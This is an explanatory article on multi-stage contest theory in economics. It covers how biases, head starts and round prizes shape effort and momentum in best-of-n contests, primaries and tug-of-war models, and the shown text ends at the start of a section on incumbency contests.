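# Favoring past winners or past losers in repeated and multi-stage contests

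## How can the result of one round change the next?

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend effort they cannot get back, and each rival's chance of winning the prize depends on how its effort compares with everyone else's. Effort can be any resource, such as money, training hours, soldiers or research staff. Patent races, election campaigns, promotions inside a firm, lawsuits and wars are all contests. Most of these take more than one round to settle. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, describes tennis as nested contests, where points make up games, games make up sets, sets make up a match, and the match is one step in a tournament.

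When a competition runs over several rounds, the result of one round can change the terms of the next, and whoever writes the rules can strengthen, weaken or reverse that link. Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whom the rules should favor, and both results hold for the contests they describe. Meyer (1992), in *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard*, studied two successive contests between identical employees and concluded that the firm should favor the winner of the first contest in the second. Barbieri and Serena (2022), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, studied a best-of-three contest between identical players and concluded that the designer should favor the loser of the first round in the second.

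### From effort to a chance of winning

Most of the literature uses one of two rules for turning effort into a chance of winning. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning is their share of total effort, as with raffle tickets. A rival who puts in 3 units of effort against an opponent's 1 wins three times out of four. In an all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins, and nobody gets their effort back, win or lose. The survey *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2023) treats both rules as cases of one formula, which raises each effort to a power before computing shares. A power of 1 gives the raffle rule, and as the power grows without limit, the formula approaches the all-pay auction, in which luck plays no part.

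A bias is any rule that makes one rival's effort or performance count for more. A multiplier scales a rival's effort up or down, while a head start adds a fixed amount to a rival's score. A head start matters less when higher stakes lead both rivals to spend more. Suppose A and B each spend 1 in a Tullock contest. Doubling the weight of A's effort gives A a 2/3 chance of winning, and so does a head start of 1. If both spend 10, the multiplier still gives A a 2/3 chance, but the head start gives A only 11/21, about 52%. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a general rule that includes both kinds of bias and notes that head starts are usually a poor way to encourage effort because they partly substitute for it.

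### What a round is worth

A rival deciding how hard to fight in one round has to consider how the result will affect the rest of the contest. The continuation value is what a rival expects to gain, net of effort, from the rounds that remain. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) measure the value of winning a round by the prize spread, which is the continuation value after a win minus the continuation value after a loss.

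Konrad works backwards through an example in which two rivals play a best-of-three contest for a prize of 1, and each round is a Tullock contest. If they have one win each, each spends 1/4 in the last round and wins half the time, for an expected net gain of 1/4. In the round before, one rival leads by a single win. The leader gets 1 by winning and falls back to a position worth 1/4 by losing, so the leader's prize spread (the difference in value between winning and losing) is 3/4. The laggard gets nothing by losing and a position worth 1/4 by winning, so the laggard's spread is 1/4. The leader therefore has three times as much at stake, even though neither rival has become stronger and no rule favors either of them.

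In that example, a past win affected the next round only through the score. It put one rival nearer the finish, and this alone can make another win more likely. Economists call this effect strategic momentum.

A designer can also make the rules of the next round depend on past results. This is called a victory-dependent bias, or a catch-up rule if it helps whoever is behind. In soccer, the team that concedes a goal kicks off, while in pool, the player who pots a ball shoots again. Barbieri and Serena add badminton, where the winner of one game serves first in the next. It is not obvious whether this helps the winner, because data they cite from the 2016 Olympics suggest that serving helps in singles and hurts in doubles.

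In some contests, winning itself makes a contestant stronger. Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014), in *Keep on Fighting*, begin with the example of research grants. A team that wins a grant carries out the research, which strengthens its next application. They call the resulting head start in later rounds a win advantage. Their other example is sales teams, where successful sellers often get better territories, more training and less paperwork. This example is mixed, because a manager chooses to provide these benefits and can stop providing them. Nobody can take back what a research team learned from its last grant, although a funder could offset the advantage. Some contests, such as wars, have no designer who could do this.

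### One round of a Tullock contest

Suppose winning the round is worth a to the first rival and b to the second. These are their prize spreads. A bias multiplies the first rival's effort by k, and p is the first rival's chance of winning. Each rival adds effort until one more unit, which costs 1, brings in exactly 1 in expected winnings. For the first rival this happens at an effort of a·p(1 − p), and for the second at b·p(1 − p). Put these efforts back into the rule for winning, and two results follow, on which Barbieri and Serena build their whole analysis:

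p = ka / (ka + b)

total effort = (a + b) · p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) measures how strongly effort affects the outcome. It peaks at 1/4 when p is 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as either rival becomes almost certain to win. For given prize spreads, rivals therefore exert the most effort in a round when they are equally likely to win it.

When one rival leads the best-of-three contest by a win, a = 3/4 and b = 1/4. With no bias (k = 1), the leader wins the next round with probability p = 3/4, and total effort is 3/16, or about 0.19. A catch-up rule that counts only a third of the leader's effort lowers p to 1/2 and raises total effort to 0.25. That is still half of the 0.5 that the rivals would exert in a deciding round, and leveling the odds cannot close this gap because the two rivals together have less at stake.

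The discouragement effect is the drop in effort when a contest becomes uneven. In the usual explanation, the laggard sees poor odds and eases off, and then the leader, facing less resistance, does too. The biased Tullock contest with equal prize spreads fits this explanation. Both rivals spend the same amount, which falls from 25% of the prize each when k is 1 to about 22% when k is 2 and 16% when k is 4.

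March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested this prediction on 192 subjects in Munich, who bought lottery tickets with points. In even pairs, each point bought one ticket. In uneven pairs, one subject got two tickets per point. With a prize of 1,000 points, theory predicts that spending falls from 250 points per person in an even pair to 222 for each member of an uneven one. In the later rounds, after subjects had some practice, those in even pairs spent 260 on average, while the weaker members of uneven pairs spent 191 and the stronger members 259. The weaker members therefore cut back more than predicted, and the stronger members hardly cut back at all. March and Sahm suggest that favorites come to expect victory and fight to avoid the disappointment of losing. However, they fitted that explanation to the data afterwards, and a two-to-one advantage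 may be too small to make favorites cut back. In another experiment they cite, by Rockenbach and Waligora, both sides cut back at four to one. Chowdhury and colleagues report contrary evidence from a laboratory lottery by Fallucchi and colleagues, in which pairs of unequal ability spent more in total than equal pairs.

The theory is also less general than its popularity suggests. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, examined the standard one-round models and found that only the biased Tullock contest described above, along with its mathematical equivalents, fits the theory exactly. In other models, unevenness can raise total effort, or can either raise or lower it depending on how the unevenness arises.

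An early win in a longer contest changes the size of the rivals' prize spreads as well as the ratio between them, so making a round lopsided does not necessarily reduce total effort. With k = 1 and a spread of 1 for each rival, the total-effort formula gives 0.5. Changing the spreads to 1.5 and 0.5 lowers total effort to about 0.38, but changing them to 2 and 1, which also makes the contest uneven, raises it to about 0.67.

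### One round of an all-pay auction

A head start works differently when luck plays no role. Suppose both rivals value the prize at v and the leader has a head start of z. If z is at least v, the laggard would have to spend at least v to win, so the laggard stays out and neither rival spends anything.

Here neither rival can settle on a fixed effort, because the other would either top it by a hair or give up, and so both randomize. The laggard never gains by spending more than v. The leader can therefore secure the prize by spending v − z, which leaves a net gain of z, and in equilibrium z is exactly what the leader expects. The laggard expects nothing. Each of them spends zero with probability z/v. The rest of the time the leader picks an effort at random between 0 and v − z, while the laggard picks one between z and v, since any smaller effort would not even cover the head start. Clark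 and colleagues give the averages:

leader's effort = (v − z)² / 2v

laggard's effort = (v² − z²) / 2v

total effort = v − z

With a prize worth v = 1 and a head start of z = 0.2, the leader spends 0.32 on average and the laggard 0.48, for a total of 0.80. The laggard spends 50% more than the leader but wins only 48% of the time. Rent dissipation, which is total effort as a share of the prize's value, falls from 100% without a head start to 80% with one, and the remaining 20% is the leader's expected gain.

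Both rivals would have spent 0.5 in an even contest, so there is discouragement here too, but nearly all of the reduction in effort comes from the leader. The opposite happened in the Munich laboratory, though the subjects there played a Tullock contest with a multiplier. The result also depends on the two rivals valuing the prize equally. If winning is worth more to the leader, as it often is when more rounds follow, the leader's average effort stays at 0.32 and the laggard's falls. Once the leader stands to gain 0.5 more than the laggard, they spend the same.

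### Effort before the win

The discussion so far has covered how rivals respond to a bias already in place when a round begins. Rivals who know the rules in advance will also react to the bias in earlier rounds. If the winner of today's round gets a head start tomorrow, the value of that head start is part of today's prize spread.

Suppose the same two rivals play two all-pay auctions in a row, each for a prize of 1. With no bias, they spend 1 in each round, for a total of 2. If the winner of round one gets a head start of 0.2 in round two, effort in round two drops to 0.80, as before. But the first winner now expects to gain 0.2 from round two and the first loser expects nothing, so winning round one is worth 1.2. The rivals therefore spend 1.2 in round one, and the total is still 2.

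If the head start goes to the first-round loser instead, effort in round two is still 0.80, but losing round one now brings an advantage worth 0.2. This reduces the prize spread in round one to 0.8 and lowers effort there, so total effort is 1.6. Both rules reduce effort in round two by the same amount and differ only in their effect on round one.

Meyer's case for favoring the early winner rests on the same effect, because the extra effort in the first contest outweighs the effort lost in the second. A catch-up rule reduces effort in the first round, so it has to make up for that loss later. In a best-of-three contest, it can do so by helping the early loser, which makes a deciding third round more likely, and rivals fight hard in a deciding round.

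### What the designer wants

All of these comparisons, like much of the literature, assume that the aim is to maximize total effort. That aim is natural for the organizer of a sports league but odd when firms compete in bribes, because less effort would then be better. Chowdhury and colleagues list other aims. The sponsor of a research competition may care only about the best single effort, and a recruiter about picking the abler candidate. A designer may also want to leave the contestants as well off as possible.

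The best bias depends on the organizer's aim. *Quality contests* (Serena, 2017) studies contests in which the organizer benefits only from the winner's entry. The organizer can then gain by excluding weak contestants, or by favoring the stronger contestant instead of leveling the contest.

Picking the abler rival can conflict even more directly with maximizing total effort. Suppose two candidates compete in a Tullock contest for a prize of 1, and one candidate's effort is twice as effective as the other's. With no bias, the abler candidate wins two times out of three, and their combined effort is about 0.44. If the contest counts only half of the abler candidate's effort, total effort rises to 0.5, the most that any multiplier can produce. But selective efficiency, the probability that the contest picks the more able rival, falls from 67% to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

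## Why does an early win in a best-of-n contest make the next win more likely?

In a best-of-n contest, the first rival to win a majority of the n rounds wins. In the best-of-three example above, the winner of the first round had three times as much at stake in the second round as the loser did. Solving the rounds from last to first gives the effect of this difference on the whole contest. The rivals are equally able, each round is an unbiased Tullock contest, and the prize is worth V.

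### The best-of-three contest, solved backwards

As in that example, a 1–1 tie is worth V/4 to each rival. At 1–0, winning the second round rather than losing it is therefore worth 3V/4 to the leader and V/4 to the laggard. The leader spends 9V/64 and the laggard 3V/64, so the leader wins the round with probability 3/4. The leader's position is worth 43V/64, which is a 3/4 chance of V plus a 1/4 chance of a tie worth V/4, minus the 9V/64 of effort. The laggard's position is worth V/64, which is a 1/4 chance of a tie worth V/4, minus the 3V/64 of effort.

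At 0–0, both rivals play for the difference between those two positions, 42V/64, and each spends a quarter of it.

| Score | Chance of reaching it | Prize spreads | Effort of each rival | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 | 42V/64 each | 21V/128 each | 21V/64 |
| 1–0 | 1 | 48V/64 and 16V/64 | 9V/64 and 3V/64 | 12V/64 |
| 1–1 | 1/4 | V each | V/4 each | 8V/64 |

Expected effort over the whole contest is 41V/64, or about 64% of the prize, and the rivals exert about half of it in the first round.

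The winner of the first round wins the contest 87.5% of the time. If every round were a coin toss, that figure would be 75%, because the first winner needs only one more win and the opponent needs two. The other 12.5 percentage points are strategic momentum, which comes from the unequal prize spreads.

The spreads differ because the rivals spend V/2 between them in the third round, so a tie at 1–1 is worth only V/4 to each. If a free coin toss settled ties instead, a tie would be worth V/2 to each. The leader would then gain V − V/2 by winning the second round and the laggard would gain V/2 − 0, so the round would be even. The leader's spread exceeds the laggard's by exactly the amount the two would spend on a deciding round.

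Team contests offer a check on this reasoning. *Team Contests with Multiple Pairwise Battles* (Fu, Lu and Pan, 2015) studies contests in which a different pair of team members meets in each round, and finds that past results do not affect later ones. In a best-of-three, the members who play the second round want their team to win but will not have to put any effort into the third. A 1–1 tie is worth half the prize to them, as it would be if a coin toss decided the third round.

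### Longer contests and the New Hampshire effect

*Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (Klumpp and Polborn, 2005) applies this model to US presidential primaries, where candidates compete state by state for a party's nomination. New Hampshire votes near the start and has only about 0.4% of the US population, but in 1980 it and Iowa together received 28% of the primary coverage on the CBS evening news and a major newswire. That year, George Bush and Ronald Reagan each put about three-quarters of their campaign budgets into states that voted before March 31, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates.

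In the model, two equally strong candidates choose how much to spend in each state, and the first to win a majority of states gets the nomination. With 99 states, the winner of the first state gets the nomination about 90% of the time. If each state were a coin toss, that figure would be 54%. The winner of the first state spends 12% of the prize's value in the second and the loser spends less than 3%, so the same candidate wins the second state about 81% of the time. In the fourth state, a candidate who has lost the first three spends about 1/5,000 as much as the front-runner.

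The first state accounts for 56% of all expected spending because neither candidate is ahead yet. The candidates rarely draw level later, but if they did, they would again spend heavily.

These figures assume that a candidate's chance of winning a state equals their share of the spending there. Klumpp and Polborn also made money matter less by raising spending to the power of 1/2 before computing shares. Tied candidates then spend less. In a best-of-three, the leader wins the second round only 56% of the time, and the winner of the first round wins the contest 78% of the time instead of 87.5%. With 49 states, the first state's share of spending falls to 19%.

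Klumpp and Polborn then compared this system with one in which every state votes on the same day. With three states, simultaneous voting raises total spending from 64% to 75% of the prize. With seven or more, the candidates spend the whole value of the prize on average, while under sequential voting they spend about 63% however many states there are. Simultaneous voting is expensive because a candidate who slightly outspends the other everywhere wins slightly more than half of the states on average, which nearly always means a majority when there are many states. This makes the race an all-pay auction in which a small edge in spending decides the winner.

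Sequential voting is cheaper mostly because both candidates cut their spending after the first result. Candidates can also skip the last few states once someone has a majority, but if that were the main reason, doubling the number of states would make the race much more expensive, and it hardly changes the cost. A party may welcome the lower spending because its nominee still has a general election to pay for.

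Deng and colleagues proved that in a best-of-n contest between equal rivals, total effort stays below the prize by a fixed margin however long the series is. The result holds for Tullock rounds with a power of up to 1 and for a wider family of similar rules. It arises because only the number of wins matters, so a win in the first round counts for as much at the end as a win in the fiftieth. If the prize goes instead to the first rival to win a set number of rounds in a row, a single loss resets the leader's run to zero, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize as the required run gets longer.

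In Klumpp and Polborn's model, an early lucky win seldom hands the nomination to the weaker candidate. They made one candidate's spending 20% more effective and found that, with 19 states, this stronger candidate wins 97% of the time under sequential voting and 58% under simultaneous voting. If the weaker candidate wins the first state, the stronger one responds by spending more, since plenty of states remain in which to recover. However, both candidates in the model know from the start who is stronger. Klumpp and Polborn acknowledge that if the candidates had to learn this from the results, early wins could mislead them and the advantage of sequential voting might disappear.

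Real primaries support the model only modestly. Klumpp and Polborn looked at ten nomination races between 1976 and 2004 without a sitting president, and the New Hampshire winner became the nominee in six. That could mean that strong candidates win everywhere. Momentum also implies that nominees should win a larger share of the later primaries than of the earlier ones. The percentages in their table show this pattern in seven of the ten races, although they count six.

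Many of these races had more than two serious candidates, and nominees may do better later because beaten rivals have dropped out or because voters like to back a winner. Klumpp and Polborn doubt the second explanation. They argue that if voters followed the crowd, a party that wanted their independent judgment would hold all its primaries on one day. This argument assumes that parties control the calendar, but Klumpp and Polborn also describe states competing for early dates. Between 1976 and 1992, the share of primary voters who had voted by the end of March rose from 23% to 43%.

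### When a tie is worth nothing

The more contestants would spend to break a tie, the less the laggard gains by reaching one. Klumpp and Polborn give an extreme example based on Super Tuesday, when many states vote at once. Suppose two states vote one after the other and all the rest vote together. If the candidates split the first two, they will spend the whole value of the prize on the final vote, so a tie is worth nothing to either. The loser of the first state therefore gives up immediately, and the front-runner wins the nomination without spending any more. Southern states created Super Tuesday partly to reduce New Hampshire's influence, but in this model it increases that influence.

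An early win also makes the next win more likely when each round is an all-pay auction. At 1–1 in a best-of-three, equal rivals spend V between them on average, so each expects a net gain of zero. At 1–0, the leader gets V by winning the second round and expects nothing after losing it, while the laggard expects nothing either way. The laggard therefore spends nothing, and the leader wins unopposed. This makes winning the first round worth V and losing it worth nothing, so the rivals spend V between them on average in that round. Average total effort equals the whole prize, compared with 41V/64 in the Tullock version, but an audience would see only one contested round.

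Making the series longer does not keep equal rivals competing after the first round. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock (2006) solved the all-pay race for any number of rounds and found that equal rivals compete only when the score is level. The loser of the first round gives up, so they compete only in that round. The solution assumes that if neither rival spends anything, the round goes to the one with more to gain. Without that rule, the leader would have to spend a tiny amount to win.

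A longer contest also magnifies small differences between the rivals. In a best-of-three, a rival who values the prize at most half as much as the opponent does gives up before the first round. In a best-of-19, even a rival who values it 90% as much gives up. When the difference is small enough for both to fight, the one who falls behind occasionally draws level, and they then fight over the full prize again, regardless of how much effort they have already made. Their total effort can therefore exceed the value of the prize, although expected total effort never does. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that this may help explain why some wars cost more than what the two sides are fighting over.

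### Prizes for single rounds

A laggard who has nothing to gain from a tie may still try hard to win a round if the round itself carries a prize. Annual championships often work this way. Each Formula 1 race rewards its winner and counts toward the season's title. In the Davis Cup, a team competition in tennis, players have earned ranking points for winning individual matches since 2009.

Konrad and Kovenock added such prizes to their all-pay race. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a final prize of 1, and the winner of each round also gets 0.1. When the score is level, both play for 1.1 and together spend 1.1 on average. When one rival leads by one win, the leader still plays for 1.1, but the laggard plays only for 0.1, because drawing level is still worth nothing. Together they spend about 0.05 on average, and the laggard wins the round only 4.5% of the time.

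A bigger lead makes the next round more even. A rival who leads by two or more wins will still be ahead after one loss, so the final prize is not at risk in that round. Both rivals compete only for the round's own prize of 0.1, spend 0.1 between them, and each win half the time. The trailing rival no longer gives up, even when far behind.

Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a rival who is far behind catches up "with a considerable probability". But that probability depends on the size of the round prizes, because the laggard must eventually close the last one-win gap, where the odds are worst. In a best-of-seven with the prizes above, a rival who is 2–0 down wins the contest only about 2% of the time, compared with 19% if every round were a coin toss. Even if each round paid as much as the contest itself, the figure would rise to only about 10%. Small round prizes therefore keep both players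 trying in the later rounds but do little to make the overall result less certain.

Round prizes also cost money, and Konrad and Kovenock added them on top of the final prize. Sela and Tsahi (2020), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions*, studied round prizes that come out of a fixed budget and found that they do not change total effort when the rivals are equal. Suppose the organizer has a budget of 1 and gives 0.2 to the winner of the second round and 0.8 to the winner of the contest. Expected effort is then 0.8 in the first round, 0.12 in the second and 0.08 in the third. The round prize raises effort in the later rounds and lowers it in the first by the same amount.

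The result is different when the rivals are unequal. If the whole budget goes to the overall winner, a much weaker rival stays out and neither side makes any effort. A first-round prize gives the weaker rival something it has a chance of winning. Sela and Tsahi show that moving some of the budget to the first round, the second round or both can raise total effort for any difference between the rivals, however small. When the difference is large, rewarding both rounds is better than rewarding only one.

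Feng and Lu (2018), in *How to split the pie*, studied a related way to divide a fixed budget, in which each rival's share depends on how many of three rounds they win. International volleyball has used such a scheme in its league tables, where a team that wins 3-0 or 3-1 gets all three points, while a 3-2 win splits them two to one. The possible divisions range from giving the overall winner the whole budget to giving a third of it for each round won. With equal prizes for each round, the score has no effect on what the next round is worth, so strategic momentum disappears.

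However, removing momentum can lower total effort. In a best-of-three Tullock contest where each rival's chance of winning a round equals their share of the effort, the rivals put in effort worth half the prize budget if each win pays a third of it. They put in effort worth 41/64 of the budget if the overall winner gets everything, even though the second round is lopsided and the third often does not matter. Feng and Lu found that the best split depends on how strongly effort decides each round. When luck plays a large part, the organizer should give everything to the overall winner. As effort becomes more decisive, the discouragement effect grows, and the best split moves gradually toward equal pay for each win. When effort is more decisive still, a wide range of splits lead the rivals to put in effort worth the entire budget, which fits Sela and Tsahi's result for equal rivals in all-pay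 auctions.

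## Does the chance to reverse a lead keep both sides fighting in a tug-of-war?

A tug-of-war has no fixed limit on rounds, unlike a best-of-n contest, in which a laggard eventually runs out of chances. The first rival to lead by a set number of round wins takes the prize. The contest works like a line with A's victory at one end and B's at the other. Each round moves a marker one step toward the winner's end, so a win by one side cancels a win by the other. A tennis game at deuce is a short tug-of-war, since a player needs a two-point lead to win it. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) gives a longer example from the time of the Crusades, when local rulers captured fortresses from one another and lost them again.

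Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, were the first to study the tug-of-war formally, as a model of two competitors in a research race. They found that the leader exerts more effort than the follower and that both exert more as the gap narrows. Because luck affects each round, they could not solve the model completely.

The side that is behind in a tug-of-war can always come back in principle, but whether it is worth trying depends on what that side would gain by drawing level.

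### All-pay rounds

Konrad and Kovenock solved the tug-of-war by removing luck, so that each round is an all-pay auction. Positions run from 0 to m. A wins a prize worth ZA if the contest reaches position 0, and B wins a prize worth ZB if it reaches position m. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by d, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

From position j, A needs at least j more wins, so winning unopposed is worth d^j · ZA to A. For B, winning unopposed from the same position is worth d^(m−j) · ZB. A is "advantaged" in position j if the first value is larger than the second. The advantage passes from A to B at some point on the line, and the rivals spend effort only there, in at most two neighboring positions that Konrad and Kovenock call the tipping states.

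Suppose both rivals value the prize at 1, d is 0.9, and victory requires a lead of two. If A wins the first round, B can draw level by winning the second, but a level score is worth nothing to either rival, as in the all-pay best-of-three. B therefore spends nothing, and A wins the second round and the prize unopposed. At the start, the prize is worth 0.9², or 0.81, and the rivals together spend that much on average in the first round. If victory required a lead of ten, the prize would be worth only 0.35 at the start. The rivals would still spend all of that, on average, in the first round, and its winner would take the next nine unopposed.

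The chance to catch up does not help the side that is behind, because it leads only to another fight in which the two sides' efforts use up the full value of winning.

Reversals become possible when the rivals are slightly unequal. If A values the prize at 1.1 and B at 1, the tipping states are the level position and the one where B leads by a win. A wins 74% of the rounds played at a level score. When B wins one instead, A keeps fighting and draws level again 21% of the time. But total effort at the level score is only about 0.35, and a slightly larger difference in values makes B give up at 0–0. This happens once A values the prize more than 1/d² times as much as B does, which is 23% more when d is 0.9 and only 2% more when d is 0.99. A lower cost of effort has the same effect as a higher value for the prize, so a small difference in ability is also enough to make B give up.

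The more patient the rivals are, the more strength matters relative to position. As d approaches 1, the stronger rival wins without effort from every position except the one where the opponent needs only one more win.

Konrad and Kovenock see this as an advantage for an organization that wants to allocate a job or a budget without a wasteful struggle. They suggest it may help explain why hiring decisions pass through several committees. Suppose A values the prize at 1.3 and B at 1, with d at 0.9. In a single all-pay auction, B would win 38% of the time, and their combined payoff after subtracting effort would be only 0.27. In a tug-of-war that requires a lead of two, A always wins and neither side exerts any effort, so the combined payoff is 1.05 even after the delay. Requiring a longer lead would only add to the delay.

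### What luck changes

The all-pay solution leaves little room for the comebacks seen in real contests. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, replaced the all-pay rounds with Tullock rounds and found that both rivals then exert effort in every position, up to the last round.

Luck has this effect because it makes a level score worth something. In a Tullock round, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning only slightly, so equal rivals stop adding effort before their combined effort uses up the full value of the prize. A laggard who draws level can expect to keep part of that value, which makes some effort to catch up worthwhile.

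The model has no discounting, and the cost of effort is half its square, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The figures below are its solution when the prize is 1 and a player needs a lead of three to win.

| Current lead | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort | Leader wins the round | Leader wins the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 50% | 50% |
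| 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 61% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 71% | 93% |

The leader works harder after the first win and then eases off, while the laggard's effort falls with every loss. Total effort falls as either side nears victory, as Harris and Vickers also found. A player two wins behind still wins the contest about 7% of the time, compared with 17% if every round were a coin toss, so strategic momentum remains strong.

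The ratio between the rivals' efforts depends only on the size of the lead. A rival who is one win ahead exerts 1.57 times as much effort as the opponent, whether winning the contest takes a lead of three or thirty. But requiring a larger lead reduces both rivals' efforts, because the prize is further away. When the score is level, each rival's effort is 0.50 if winning takes a lead of one, 0.37 if it takes a lead of two, and 0.34 if it takes a lead of three.

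The rising cost of effort accounts for much of this perseverance. It discourages the leader from adding more effort, so the ratio of efforts is only the square root of the ratio of prize spreads. If every unit of effort costs the same, as in the earlier Tullock examples, the two ratios are equal. A rival who is one win ahead then wins the next round 81% of the time, and one who is two ahead wins it 98% of the time. Luck keeps the laggard from giving up completely, but the laggard may exert little effort.

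Karagözoğlu and colleagues argue that their model fits behavior better than the all-pay version, citing a laboratory tug-of-war in which subjects spent more in later rounds than the all-pay theory predicts. They recommend noisy rounds to organizers who want a close contest. They also mention a conjecture by Moscarini and Smith that the best scoring rule would penalize the leader.

### Money with no other use

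All of these models let a rival save effort by easing off. *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War* (Klumpp, 2021) removes that option by giving each rival a fixed budget and making any money left at the end worthless. One of Klumpp's examples is two start-ups that rent out electric scooters and enter one city after another. Their founders have raised money from investors and care only about beating the other firm.

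In the equilibrium that Klumpp found, both rivals spend the same percentage of their remaining budgets in each round, so their relative budgets and their chances of winning a round never change. If their budgets are equal, each side spends its remaining budget divided by the expected number of rounds left. For example, if a side needs a three-round lead to win, each spends one-ninth of its remaining budget when the score is level, one-eighth when one side leads by one, and one-fifth when one side leads by two. An early win brings a side closer to overall victory but does not make it more likely to win the next round.

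A player who is behind and unlikely to win has no reason to hold back when the money has no other use. Klumpp's solution requires luck to matter a good deal in each round (effort enters the Tullock formula with a power of at most 1/2), and he confirmed part of it numerically.

### A penalty for losing

The side that is behind may also keep fighting to delay defeat. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, studied a tug-of-war with all-pay rounds in which losing is worse than fighting forever. They had in mind wars between a large power and a small one that is fighting for its existence.

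Suppose defeat carries a penalty of 1 and the discount factor d is 0.9. A laggard who is one loss from defeat can lose this round and suffer the penalty one round later, which is worth −0.90 today. If the laggard instead wins this round and then gives up, the penalty arrives three rounds from now and is worth −0.73 today. The laggard will therefore spend up to 0.17 on this round just to delay the penalty. A laggard who is two losses from defeat will spend up to 0.15, because the penalty is already further away and delaying it is worth less today.

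The leader has to match these efforts to finish the contest. Both rivals therefore fight harder as either nears defeat, whereas Karagözoğlu and colleagues found that total effort falls. The extra resistance seldom changes the result. On a line of ten positions where winning is worth 3, a laggard on the brink of defeat wins the next round only about 11% of the time. The incentive also depends on impatience. If d is 0.99, the most this laggard will spend falls from 0.17 to 0.02.

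A penalty for losing can also stop the fighting altogether. If the penalty is large relative to the prize, or the two ends of the line are far apart, there may be a stretch in the middle where neither rival makes any effort. Winning from there would take many rounds against an opponent who resists harder and harder, and victory is not worth that much effort. A tied round does not move the marker, so it stays where it is, which cannot happen in Konrad and Kovenock's model. Agastya and McAfee compare this outcome to the long lulls in the Hundred Years War and to peaceful coexistence in the Cold War. For some prizes and penalties, the contest has one equilibrium that ends in a draw and another in which the rivals fight to the finish, so the theory cannot predict which will occur.

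Agastya and McAfee acknowledge a weakness in their results. If both sides fight hardest late in a war, more soldiers should die as it nears its end, and they write that this "seems implausible for many conflicts."

### Why a longer contest does not use up the prize

Deng and colleagues proved that when rounds are noisy and losing carries no penalty, total effort in a tug-of-war stays below the prize by a fixed margin, as in a best-of-n contest. This holds however large a lead the contest requires, even though the rivals could trade wins for hundreds of rounds, exerting a little effort in each.

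Their equations give the following totals for Tullock rounds in which every unit of effort costs the same. In the last column, the first rival to win a set number of rounds in a row wins the contest.

| Number required | Effort if that is the lead needed | Effort if that is the run of wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the prize | 50% of the prize |
| 2 | 62.8% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 63.2% | 78.2% |
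| 5 | 63.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 94.3% |

Making a tug-of-war longer by requiring a lead of more than two wins adds almost nothing, because a rival who falls two wins behind nearly gives up. When the required lead is ten, the winner of the first round wins the contest 91% of the time. If each round were a coin toss, it would be 55%.

Deng and colleagues trace the problem to a property called exchangeability. A contest is exchangeable if the order of past wins does not matter. A tug-of-war is exchangeable because, for example, A is one win ahead whether A wins, loses and wins again, or wins twice and then loses. Best-of-n contests are exchangeable too.

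The first round has a lasting effect because of exchangeability, which means that the order of wins and losses does not matter. Suppose the rivals have played 50 rounds and are about to play the 51st. Losing the first round and winning this one would leave a rival in the same position as winning the first and losing this one. Given the results in between, winning now is therefore worth as much as having won the first round. This lets a lead keep growing until the trailing rival stops resisting.

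### When a lead can vanish

A contest that requires consecutive wins is not exchangeable. Suppose the prize goes to the first rival to win two rounds in a row, and A wins the first round and B the second. B now needs one more win, while A needs two. In a tug-of-war they would be level. A leader who loses one round loses the whole lead and falls behind, so both rivals always have a reason to keep trying. If the contest requires ten wins in a row, the winner of the first round wins the contest only 56% of the time.

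Deng and colleagues also considered a tug-of-war with random resets. After each round that does not end the contest, the score has a fixed chance of returning to zero. With any positive chance of a reset, total effort comes close to the full value of the prize if the required lead is large enough. For example, with a 5% chance of a reset and a required lead of 100, even a player who won every round would have less than a 1% chance of reaching that lead before a reset. A lead still discourages the player who is behind, but a reset usually erases it before it decides the contest.

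These contests share a property that Deng and colleagues call transient dominance. In almost every run of the contest, A's prospects are close to worthless at one moment and B's are at another. With a threshold of 1%, for example, a position is weak for a rival if that rival's continuation value is at most 1% of the prize, and the contest must pass through a weak position for A and a weak position for B with a probability of at least 99%.

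This property ensures that the rivals' combined effort is worth nearly as much as the prize. At the start, there is at least a 99% chance that the contest will reach a point where A's remaining prospects are worth at most 1% of the prize. If it never does, A gains at most the whole prize. A's expected net gain is therefore no more than about 2% of the prize, and the same is true for B. Since the rivals' effort and net gains must add up to the value of the prize, their effort is worth at least 96% of it.

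In an ordinary tug-of-war, the chance to reverse a lead does not keep both sides fighting, because the rival who gets ahead first usually stays ahead. A rival who stays ahead is never in a weak position, and each side has an even chance of being that rival, so each expects to keep about 18% of the prize.

Transient dominance is also necessary for nearly full rent dissipation, but this is less useful than the result that temporary leads produce high effort. If the rivals are going to spend more than 99% of the prize, their expected net gains at the start add up to less than 1% of it. Both rivals therefore start in a weak position, which already satisfies the condition for transient dominance.

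### Incumbents in a changing market

Deng and colleagues apply this to markets in which technology or tastes shift from time to time. In their iterated incumbency contest, a coin toss makes one firm the incumbent. In each later round, the market shifts with some probability, and the two firms then fight for incumbency. Otherwise the incumbent keeps its position without a fight. The incumbent after the last round gets the prize.

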